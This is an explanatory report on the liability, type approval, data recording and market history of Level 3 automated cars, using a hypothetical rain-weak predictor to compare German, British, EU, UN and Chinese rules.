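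The same driver in Britain would normally keep her criminal immunity, because pressing an available button isn't tampering. But under the 2018 act, the insurer doesn't have to compensate her for her own injuries if the accident was wholly due to her negligence in letting the car start driving itself when that was inappropriate. Anyone she injured could still claim. The British approach seems a sensible benchmark for the alternatives, since it punishes tampering but deals with honest mistakes through compensation.

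### What a documented weakness means for the manufacturer

The standards discussed earlier require manufacturers to look for weaknesses and record them, and those records become evidence in a lawsuit. A test report showing that the predictor misses 2% of cut-ins in heavy rain proves both that the company looked for weaknesses and that it knew about this one.

German law gives an injured person two main grounds for a claim against the manufacturer, strict product liability and general tort law, which requires fault. *Außervertragliche Haftung für selbstfahrende Fahrzeuge* (Schwartz, 2025) covers both alongside the Road Traffic Act. In a 2009 case about airbags that inflated without a collision, the Federal Court of Justice held that a manufacturer must first take possible and reasonable design measures. It must warn users of any remaining danger, and it may not sell the product if the danger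 is too great for a warning to be enough. The manufacturer's duty continues after sale, so it must respond when it learns of a new weakness from its cars on the road.

The earlier invented example, with three missed cut-ins in heavy rain per 1,000 automated hours, shows how "reasonable" might be applied. A fleet of 10,000 cars that each drive 1,000 automated hours a year would have 30,000 misses a year. If one miss in 10,000 injures somebody, the company can expect three injuries a year. A rain monitor that keeps the feature off in 27 of every 30 rainy hours would prevent 2.7 of them, leaving aside the injuries that people cause when they drive instead. At €40 a car, the monitor costs €400,000. If each injury costs €100,000, the monitor saves €270,000 a year and recovers its cost in about 18 months. A court wouldn't decide the case on this sum alone, but a company that had these figures and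 left out the monitor would find its decision hard to defend.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes such records easier to obtain. It explicitly covers software and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Cars sold before then remain under the 1985 rules. The injured person still has to prove a defect, the damage and the link between them, but a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product breached mandatory safety requirements, and it can ease the burden of proof where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

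A manufacturer can normally escape strict liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. A company whose own engineers measured the rain problem can't use this defence. If the company still controls the software, it also can't escape liability by showing that the car was safe when it left the factory and only became unsafe because of a bad update, or because it lacked an update needed to keep it safe.

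A known weakness doesn't automatically make the car defective, though. The legal test is whether the car is as safe as people are entitled to expect, and no driver, human or automated, avoids every collision. A car whose predictor is worse in rain but still better than a careful human driver might pass. If the company excluded rain and fitted a reliable monitor, its test report would help show that the exclusion worked. The report is most damaging when the company knew about the weakness, left rain inside the ODD and did nothing else.

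Britain is outside the directive and keeps its Consumer Protection Act 1987. But its automated vehicles law makes it an offence for the authorised entity to withhold certain safety information from the regulator, with a heavier penalty if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result. A company there would take a considerable risk by leaving the rain results out of its safety case.

### Whether a warning in the manual can shift the duty

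A manual instruction such as "Do not use this feature in heavy rain" defines the feature's intended use. In Germany, a driver who switches the feature on in heavy rain breaks the rules, and one who meets heavy rain on the way may have to take over if it is obvious that the rain is heavy. The instruction shifts some responsibility from the manufacturer to the driver, but section 1a still requires the manufacturer to build a car that recognises when the driver needs to take over.

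The warning "You may use this feature in heavy rain, but watch the road closely" is much weaker. It takes away the driver's right under section 1b to look away. The feature is then really Level 2 in heavy rain, so it arguably doesn't meet the conditions of section 1a. A driver who reads in heavy rain could be negligent, since according to the German government's evaluation, drivers may not turn away when they have only an assistance system. But the manufacturer must make a binding declaration that the car meets the conditions for automated driving, so it would be relying on a warning that contradicts its own declaration.

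Such a warning gives the manufacturer little protection under product liability law. Under the directive, instructions and warnings help determine what safety people can expect, but according to its recitals, a warning can't by itself make an otherwise defective product safe. Under the recitals, foreseeable misuse also includes mistakes from a lack of concentration, which Level 3 features encourage. A court may reduce the commuter's compensation if her fault contributed to her injuries, but it can't reduce the claim of the motorcyclist beside her on that ground, because he never saw the manual and did nothing wrong.

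In Britain, the manual has even less effect on criminal liability. *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, by the barristers' chambers 39 Essex, explains that the government's authorisation specifies how the driver engages the feature and the locations and circumstances in which it satisfies the self-driving test. A manufacturer therefore can't narrow the user's immunity by printing a stricter limit in the manual.

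A warning is still worth giving, such as a short on-screen message before the feature switches on, but it can't replace the monitor.

### How far the EU AI Act reaches

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them, understand their limits and intervene. At first sight, this rule on human oversight appears relevant to a driver who must take over.

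Article 14 mostly doesn't apply directly to type-approved cars. The AI Act exempts AI safety components in products covered by the EU's vehicle-approval laws from nearly all its requirements for high-risk systems. But it also amended those laws so that the European Commission must take the requirements into account when it writes detailed rules for such components. Human oversight requirements can therefore apply to a Level 3 car through future approval rules, but a driver injured today can't simply argue that her car breached Article 14.

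That is probably fortunate for Level 3, because Article 14 describes a person who can monitor the system and detect anomalies. Applied literally, it would require the commuter to supervise the predictor, which is a Level 2 task. The article allows oversight to vary with the system's autonomy and context, so the Commission could satisfy its purpose with takeover requests, driver monitoring and a reliable stop. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages list among the main open problems how road liability fits with the new AI rules and how insurers and manufacturers should divide the cost of a crash.

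### Blaming the driver for the system's limits

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who had little control over an automated system but is blamed when it fails. A Level 3 driver fits this description well. The manufacturer chooses the ODD, the monitor and the time budget, but the driver can be held liable for responding too slowly. German law also presumes that the driver is at fault. *Dobrindt Entwurf setzt vollautonomem Fahren rechtliche Grenzen*, the law firm Noerr's commentary on the bill behind the 2017 law, called the car's recorded data "a ticking time bomb" for a driver who takes over slowly.

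Hindsight makes this worse, because after a crash everybody can see that the rain was heavy and that the car ahead was braking. The driver was looking at a screen, as the law allowed, and drivers in the Gothenburg study took about 15 seconds to return to normal attention. The German Road Safety Council's *Psychologische Anforderungen an die Nutzung automatisierter Fahrfunktionen* (2022) argues that the technical division of tasks doesn't match the mental difficulty of what remains for the driver. The duty to monitor and the duty to be ready to take over are also easily confused. The council's own summary states that automation doesn't release drivers from permanent monitoring, then explains this as being able to take over whenever asked, and only the explanation fits section 1b.

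There are still good reasons to leave the driver with some duties. She alone decides whether to drink before the trip, sleep, or finish an email after a takeover request. Drivers who faced no consequences for ignoring these requests would have less reason to answer them, and other road users would bear more of the risk from cars stopped in live lanes. These duties are also easy to understand and take little effort to meet.

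The driver's duty becomes unfair when it requires her to notice things that only a supervising driver would see. German courts can avoid this by reading "obvious circumstances" narrowly, so that it covers a burst tyre, smoke in the cabin or a cloudburst that the car has clearly warned her it can't handle, but not a gradual loss of detection range. British law sets a clearer limit by ending her immunity after a proper demand and a fixed period, but it requires her to prove facts that she can establish only with data from the car. That burden would be easier to justify if the act also required courts to presume those facts in her favour whenever the company failed to produce the data.

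## Approval, recorded data and the Level 3 cars sold so far

Unlike a court, which judges a weak predictor after a crash, an approval authority has to judge it before the car goes on sale, mostly from evidence the manufacturer supplies. Under UN Regulation No. 157, that evidence consists of documents, track tests and road tests. Regulation No. 185 puts more weight on how the company manages safety and argues that the car is safe.

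### What Regulation No. 157 would ask about rain

The United Nations text requires a Level 3 system to detect and compensate for environmental conditions that shorten its detection range. The manufacturer has to describe how the system does this, for example by staying off, slowing the car or handing control to the driver. Read strictly, the clause doesn't cover a predictor that tracks a neighbouring car well but wrongly predicts its movement. That failure falls under a broader requirement that the manufacturer's hazard analysis include situations inside the ODD in which the system interprets its surroundings incorrectly.

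The manufacturer must also show that the system doesn't increase risk compared with manual driving, both overall and in each safety-relevant scenario. So a good record on dry roads can't make up for missed cut-ins in heavy rain, as long as heavy rain is a separate scenario. If the manufacturer uses a single "cut-in" scenario for all weather, the example predictor's 2% miss rate in heavy rain is hidden by the 0.16% average. A competent assessor should notice this, since the regulation requires assessors to know the SOTIF standard as well as the standard on faults.

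Assessors only spot-check selected hazards. The manufacturer holds the detailed analysis as confidential material, but must open it for inspection during the assessment and keep it for ten years after production ends. An assessor who doesn't ask for cut-in results split by weather may never see them.

On the track, the authority tests cut-ins at several speeds and distances, including some difficult ones. In one of the regulation's models, a cut-in is difficult if braking at less than 5 metres per second squared can't prevent a collision, and unavoidable if even braking at 7.6 can't. The authority tests in conditions that let the feature switch on, but no test has to take place in rain. The manufacturer covers untested conditions in its documents.

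The track test measures whether the car avoids the collision. A car that misses the early signs of a cut-in can still pass by braking late and hard, which works well on dry asphalt. Repeated tests can also fail to reveal rare errors. If an authority wetted the track and staged 20 cut-ins, a predictor that misses 2% of such cut-ins would have about a two-in-three chance of detecting all 20.

The authority also simulates a fault in at least one unit and checks how the car reacts. This test doesn't help with a predictor that is weak in rain, because the predictor has no fault to simulate.

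Road tests cover at least five hours in heavy congestion and, if the ODD includes it, ten in free-flowing traffic. The authority may also end testing after 16 hours once the car has encountered all the mandatory scenarios. A change in the weather and a check that the feature won't switch on in the wrong weather are only "recommended" scenarios. If neither comes up, the manufacturer can supply its own results.

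In the example, heavy rain falls in 3% of hours. Sixteen hours chosen at random contain about 29 minutes of it, with two or three cut-ins, and the chance that the predictor misses at least one is about 5%. If it rained heavily for all 16 hours, the car would meet 80 cut-ins, and that chance would rise to 80%. The authority chooses the route and the time, so it could improve the test considerably by waiting for a wet week, without any change to the regulation.

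One clause on road tests is directly relevant to silent failures. It requires assessors to examine both the driving inside the declared ODD and any stretch where the system inadvertently left the ODD without correctly ending its operation. For rain, they can do this only if the test car carries an instrument that measures rain independently of the system.

Where the manufacturer gathered its evidence also matters. *ALKS*, by the Dutch approval authority RDW, explains that a manufacturer must name the countries for which it wants approval. Britain has to recognise approvals from other parties to the treaty but still looks at the local evidence. The Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles* includes adequate validation in Great Britain among the points to confirm, so a predictor tested mainly in Arizona would need more work.

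### What Regulation No. 185 would ask

Under Regulation No. 185, the authority would also examine the company. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on Automated Driving Systems* lists a safety management system among the main requirements. This system is the company's set of processes for finding hazards, deciding what to do about them and checking the results. For the rain problem, an auditor could ask who splits the test results by weather, who saw the 2% figure, and who had the power to delay the launch because of it.

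Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft global text, treats the safety case as central to approval. A manufacturer that excludes heavy rain might claim that the car doesn't drive itself in heavy rain. That claim depends on three others, each of which needs its own evidence: that the predictor is still good just below the rain limit, that the monitor detects rain above it, and that drivers take over safely in a downpour.

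Writing the argument down exposes its weak points. If the monitor detects heavy rain in only 27 of 30 hours, the claim that the car doesn't drive in heavy rain is false. The manufacturer then has to make the weaker claim that the car seldom drives in heavy rain and that the remaining 0.3 missed cut-ins per 1,000 hours are acceptable. An assessor can ask why 0.3 is acceptable when 3 was not.

Simulation can supply thousands of rainy cut-ins, but the manufacturer has to show that they resemble real ones. For example, a simulation might give a miss rate of 0.8%, while real recordings contain 3 misses in 150 cut-ins, or 2%. If the true rate were 0.8%, chance alone would produce three or more misses in 150 cut-ins about 12% of the time. The recordings therefore neither confirm nor refute the simulation, and the manufacturer needs to record more real cut-ins in rain before it can rely on the simulated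 ones. Regulation No. 157 avoids part of this problem by not letting simulation replace its track and road tests.

The main objection to safety cases is that the manufacturer writes the argument and chooses the evidence. Sidley notes that authorities may demand demonstrations, audits or further tests, but they have to know what to ask for, and the regulation doesn't always help. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the United Kingdom found that some requirements had no matching assessment rule and some assessment rules had no matching requirement. Without a fixed pass mark, one country's authority could also accept a miss rate that another would reject, and under the 1958 agreement the more lenient approval would be valid in both countries.

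| Part of the approval | Evidence on rain | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| No. 157: documents | Hazard analysis and the strategy for rain | Hazards that assessors don't select |
| No. 157: track tests | Cut-ins avoided, usually in the dry | Rare errors and spray from real traffic |
| No. 157: road tests | Behaviour in whatever weather occurs | Heavy rain that doesn't fall |
| No. 185: management audit | Who found the weakness and who decided the response | A poor result from a good process |
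| No. 185: safety case | Miss rates, monitor performance and takeover results | Gaps that nobody challenges |
| No. 185: simulation | Thousands of rainy cut-ins | Differences between simulated and real rain |
| No. 185: reports after sale | Errors on customers' journeys | Errors that the car doesn't notice |

### What the recorder stores

Regulation No. 157 requires every car to carry a data recorder for automated driving, and the feature can't switch on unless the recorder is working. The recorder stores events with a date and time and links them to the software version installed in the car at that time.

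| Subject | What the recorder must store | What it need not store |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | When the system was switched on or off | Rain, light or location |
| Takeover request | The time and a general reason, such as a planned event, an unplanned event, an unavailable driver or a system failure | Which unplanned event it was |
| Driver's response | Use of the off switch, or an override by steering, braking or accelerating | Where she was looking |
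| Stop | The start of the minimal risk manoeuvre | Where the car stopped |
| Emergency | The start and end of an emergency manoeuvre, and any detected collision | What the predictor expected |

All unplanned events share one code, so the recorder's data alone can't show that rain prompted a request. The list of driver responses also has no separate entry for an attentive driver who answers a request by taking hold of the wheel, which seems to be a gap.

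Recorded times may be off by up to one second. If the recorder shows a takeover request at 12:00:00 and a steering override at 12:00:03, the driver may have taken anywhere from one to five seconds to respond. That is precise enough to identify a driver who finished an email before responding, but not to distinguish a two-second response from a four-second one.

A silent failure leaves little in the recorded data. If the predictor misses a cut-in and the cars collide, the recorder stores the collision and perhaps an emergency manoeuvre, but no takeover request. If the car avoids the collision by braking at 4.5 metres per second squared, the braking doesn't count as an emergency manoeuvre, and the recorder need not store anything about the miss.

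The data must survive a serious crash and remain readable without the car's main power supply. When the memory is full, new entries replace the oldest. A note in the regulation mentions a possible minimum of 2,500 entries, which one country's study equated with about six months of use. If an injured person waits a year to make a claim, the entries could therefore have been overwritten, unless somebody copied them or the car was not driven after the crash.

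The newer rules may add images to the recorded data. A May 2026 proposal for the global text, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, specified images from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after it. These would show the rain and the car cutting in, but not a takeover request issued ten seconds before the event. Recording at the edge of the ODD remains unsettled. In the October 2026 discussions, the United Kingdom set out three options for what a feature that relies on a driver should record after it leaves its ODD, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

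### Reports after sale, and four rates to ask for

Regulation No. 157 requires the manufacturer to monitor incidents that the engaged system causes and report critical ones to the authority. Regulation No. 185 makes monitoring part of the safety argument, so the incident rate claimed before sale can be compared with the rate on the road.

The comparison is useful only if a known weakness can become reportable. Proposed guidance, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, covers performance limitations inside the declared ODD that pose an unreasonable risk or exceed expected variability or acceptable degradation. If the safety case allowed for a 2% miss rate in rain, a 2% rate on the road might not need a report, but a 5% rate should. The authority has good reason to insist that manufacturers state a rate, because without one there would be no baseline.

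Four rates would give a reviewer a reasonable first view of a Level 3 fleet. The examples below use the invented figure of 90 showers per 1,000 automated hours. They assume that the monitor detects 81 of these showers and requests a takeover each time, and that drivers respond as predicted by the curve fitted to the earlier phone-game results.

| Rate | Example per 1,000 hours | What a poor value may mean | Can the No. 157 recorder supply it? |
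|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover requests per hour | 0.081 for rain | An oversensitive monitor or a patchy ODD | The total, but not the share due to rain |
| Requests unanswered after ten seconds | 5 of 81 | Unclear signals or sleepy drivers | Yes |
| Stops in a traffic lane | At most 1 | The car can't reach the hard shoulder | No, because it need not store where the car stopped |
| Limits crossed without a request | 9 of 90 showers | The monitor misses heavy rain | No, because it need not store the rain |

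None of these rates means much on its own. If an update made the monitor less sensitive, so that it detected only 45 showers, requests would fall by almost half and the fleet would look better on the first measure, but the number of showers entered without a request would rise from 9 to 45. A reviewer should also exclude requests that the driver caused by pressing a pedal or using the indicator, which the recorder marks separately.

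Measuring the last rate requires an outside reference, such as weather-radar data matched to each car's position and time. Manufacturers can often do this matching with data from connected cars, subject to privacy law, but Regulation No. 157 doesn't require it. The last rate is the only one of the four that directly measures the problem with a weak monitor. An authority could require that data before accepting a rain exclusion.

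Fleets also produce evidence much faster than test drivers do. A thousand cars that each drive themselves for 100 hours a year would encounter about 9,000 heavy showers in that year. If the monitor missed only one in ten of them, the manufacturer could confirm this within a few months of wet weather.

### When an update reopens the approval

If the manufacturer retrains the predictor on more rainy recordings, the miss rate might fall from 2% to 1% in heavy rain but rise from 0.1% to 0.15% in the dry. Over 1,000 hours, the car would then miss 1.5 cut-ins in rain instead of 3, and 7.3 in the dry instead of 4.85. The total would rise from 7.85 to 8.8, so the update would make the car worse overall despite halving misses in rain.

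Because this can happen, a retrained component can't count as a minor repair. A document summarised by GlobalAutoRegs treats retraining as creating a new version of the system, which engineers must validate and assess again before a controlled update. Under Regulation No. 157, the manufacturer must tell the authority about every modification to the approved type. The authority can record it as a *revision* if significant adverse effects are unlikely, grant an *extension* after more tests or inspections, or require a new approval. (The clause on revisions also asks whether the foot controls still comply, which looks like a leftover from another regulation.)

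Choosing between a revision and an extension is difficult for a learned component, because a small change in the training data can alter behaviour that nobody meant to change. The safest approach is to repeat the full set of tests, split by weather, for every release. This costs little once the manufacturer has automated it, though new road tests remain expensive.

The Netherlands has suggested a lighter procedure in a presentation for an October 2026 UN session on AI, listed by GlobalAutoRegs. It would audit how a company manages its AI, including its data and its control of changes, instead of re-approving each model update. This would let a manufacturer fix a dangerous weakness sooner. It would also allow the update in the example if the company itself checked only performance in rain.

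### The cars that reached the road

Honda leased the first Level 3 cars to customers in March 2021, a batch of 100 Legend saloons in Japan. Mercedes-Benz followed in Germany in 2022 with Drive Pilot, and later offered it in California and Nevada. BMW added Personal Pilot L3 to its 7 Series in Germany in 2024. In December 2025, China's industry ministry issued its first two Level 3 permits, for a Changan Deepal saloon and an Arcfox Alpha S.

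| Car | Top speed | Road and traffic | Weather | Light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda Legend | About 50 km/h, after starting below about 30 | Congested expressways | No heavy rain, heavy snow or thick fog | No blinding low sun |
| Mercedes Drive Pilot | 60 km/h, later 95 in Germany; 64 in the US | Mapped motorways, behind another vehicle | No rain or near-freezing temperatures at launch | Daylight at launch |
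| BMW Personal Pilot L3 | 60 km/h | Motorways with separated carriageways | Poor weather excluded | Day and night |
| Changan Deepal | 50 km/h | One lane of named Chongqing expressways, in congestion | Not stated in the permit notice | Not stated in the permit notice |
| Arcfox Alpha S | 80 km/h | One lane of named Beijing expressways | Not stated in the permit notice | Not stated in the permit notice |

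All of these limits exclude certain conditions. For Honda's system, Japan's transport ministry excluded rain, snow, fog and backlight that prevent it from recognising surrounding vehicles or the lane, rather than setting a maximum rainfall rate. This definition matches the danger, but it requires the system to detect its own failure to recognise them. Mercedes instead added a runtime monitor that doesn't depend on the camera, a sensor in the wheel arch that detects a wet road.

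Excluding all rain and darkness removes far more driving time than excluding heavy rain alone, which took only 30 of 1,000 hours in the example. The great advantage of the broader exclusion for the manufacturer is that it is much easier to prove that a road is wet than to prove how well a predictor works at eight millimetres of rain an hour.

The makers don't appear to have published crash rates or takeover rates for any of these features, and the fleets were too small for a lack of reported crashes to be strong evidence of safety. If careful drivers cause one injury crash in 100,000 hours, a maker needs about 300,000 hours without such a crash to show with 95% confidence that a feature is no worse. Honda's 100 cars would take 30 years to reach that total if each drove itself for 100 hours a year.

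### China's permits and its standard

The two Chinese permits started a trial in which companies named in the permits operate the cars on the approved roads, so a private buyer couldn't order one and use the feature. This gives the authorities more control over who drives, but drivers working for a fleet operator may respond to takeover requests better than ordinary owners.

China's mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, came out on 30 July 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it will apply to new types from 1 July 2027 and to all types from 1 July 2028. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems : Proposal for a new UN Regulation* (2026) reports that China's representative said the national rules are based on the draft global text, with additional and more detailed provisions.

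If the driver doesn't take over, a Level 3 car must try to stop safely at the roadside without obstructing traffic. It may stop in its own lane if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe. UN Regulation No. 157 exempts cars limited to 60 km/h from having to change lanes, but the summary of the Chinese standard mentions no such exception. If there is none, the Changan and the Arcfox, whose permits cover driving in a single lane, may need to be able to change lanes before July 2028.

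### Why some makers left and others are coming

In February 2025, Stellantis presented a Level 3 system for speeds up to 60 km/h that it said would also work at night and in light rain. Reuters reported that August that the company had shelved the system because of high costs, technical challenges and doubts about demand. Mercedes left Drive Pilot out of the S-Class it revised in January 2026, and BMW dropped Personal Pilot L3 from the 7 Series it revised later that year. Press reports attributed both decisions to weak demand and high cost.

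The costs come from the features that make Level 3 acceptable. The car needs a lidar, backup steering and braking, precise maps and a driver monitor, and the manufacturer has to validate the whole system. According to RDW, the manufacturer also has ultimate responsibility for fully automated driving, unlike with driver assistance. A supervised Level 2 system leaves more of that responsibility with the driver, and recent UN rules let such systems do more of the driving. Mercedes has turned to a supervised system that also works in cities, though it is still developing a Level 3 feature for higher speeds.

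General Motors and Ford, by contrast, both plan to offer "eyes-off" driving in 2028. GM announced in October 2025 that it would start with the electric Cadillac Escalade IQ. It cited 700 million miles of hands-free driving with its Super Cruise system and no reported crash attributed to it. That shows long experience with motorways, but Super Cruise is Level 2, so a human was supposed to be watching throughout. Ford announced its plan in January 2026, on a new platform for cheaper electric cars, and said that developing the electronics itself would reduce their cost.

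The American makers will probably sell these cars under looser federal rules than their European rivals face. The US road-safety agency, NHTSA, is updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving and plans to take comments until July 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Safety cases are among the possible topics, but voluntary guidance can't require a company to disclose its test results in rain.

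### How far narrow limits explain weak demand

Drive Pilot and Personal Pilot L3 each cost roughly €6,000 in Germany. Suppose the commuter keeps the car for four years, so the option costs her about €1,500 a year, and that she drives on motorways for 180 hours a year. Of that motorway time, 20% is in jams below 60 km/h, and 60% is in traffic where she would accept following a lorry at 95 km/h. The road is dry for 85% of her hours, and 60% of her hours are dry and in daylight.

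| Feature | Usable hours a year | Cost per usable hour |
|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h, dry, daylight only | 22 | €69 |
| 60 km/h, dry, day and night | 31 | €49 |
| 95 km/h, dry, daylight only | 65 | €23 |
| 130 km/h, dry, day and night | 153 | €10 |

Few people would pay €69 an hour to read email in a traffic jam, but some would pay €10. In this example, raising the speed limit helps much more than allowing night driving, and heavy rain hardly matters to the buyer. A maker therefore has little commercial reason to solve heavy rain first. The calculation leaves out the irritation of repeated takeover requests, which would lower the value of each usable hour.

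There is some evidence that the features' limits were not the only reason they were withdrawn. BMW's feature worked at night and Mercedes raised the top speed of its feature to 95 km/h, yet both companies still withdrew them. But BMW kept the low speed, and Mercedes sold the faster version for only about a year, in an expensive car, so neither company tested a wide ODD at a moderate price.

Competition from Level 2 is probably the other large part of the explanation. A supervised system costs less, works on more roads and in more weather, and already relieves the driver of steering. Level 3 adds only the right to look away, so it has to offer that right for much of the journey to justify its price. Raising the top speed to 130 km/h would make that possible, but the car would have to detect hazards from further away and would have less time to correct a wrong prediction. The extra hours of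 use that would attract buyers are therefore the hardest to prove safe. If Ford can offer those hours in a cheaper car and buyers still choose supervised driving, narrow operating limits will no longer be a convincing explanation.
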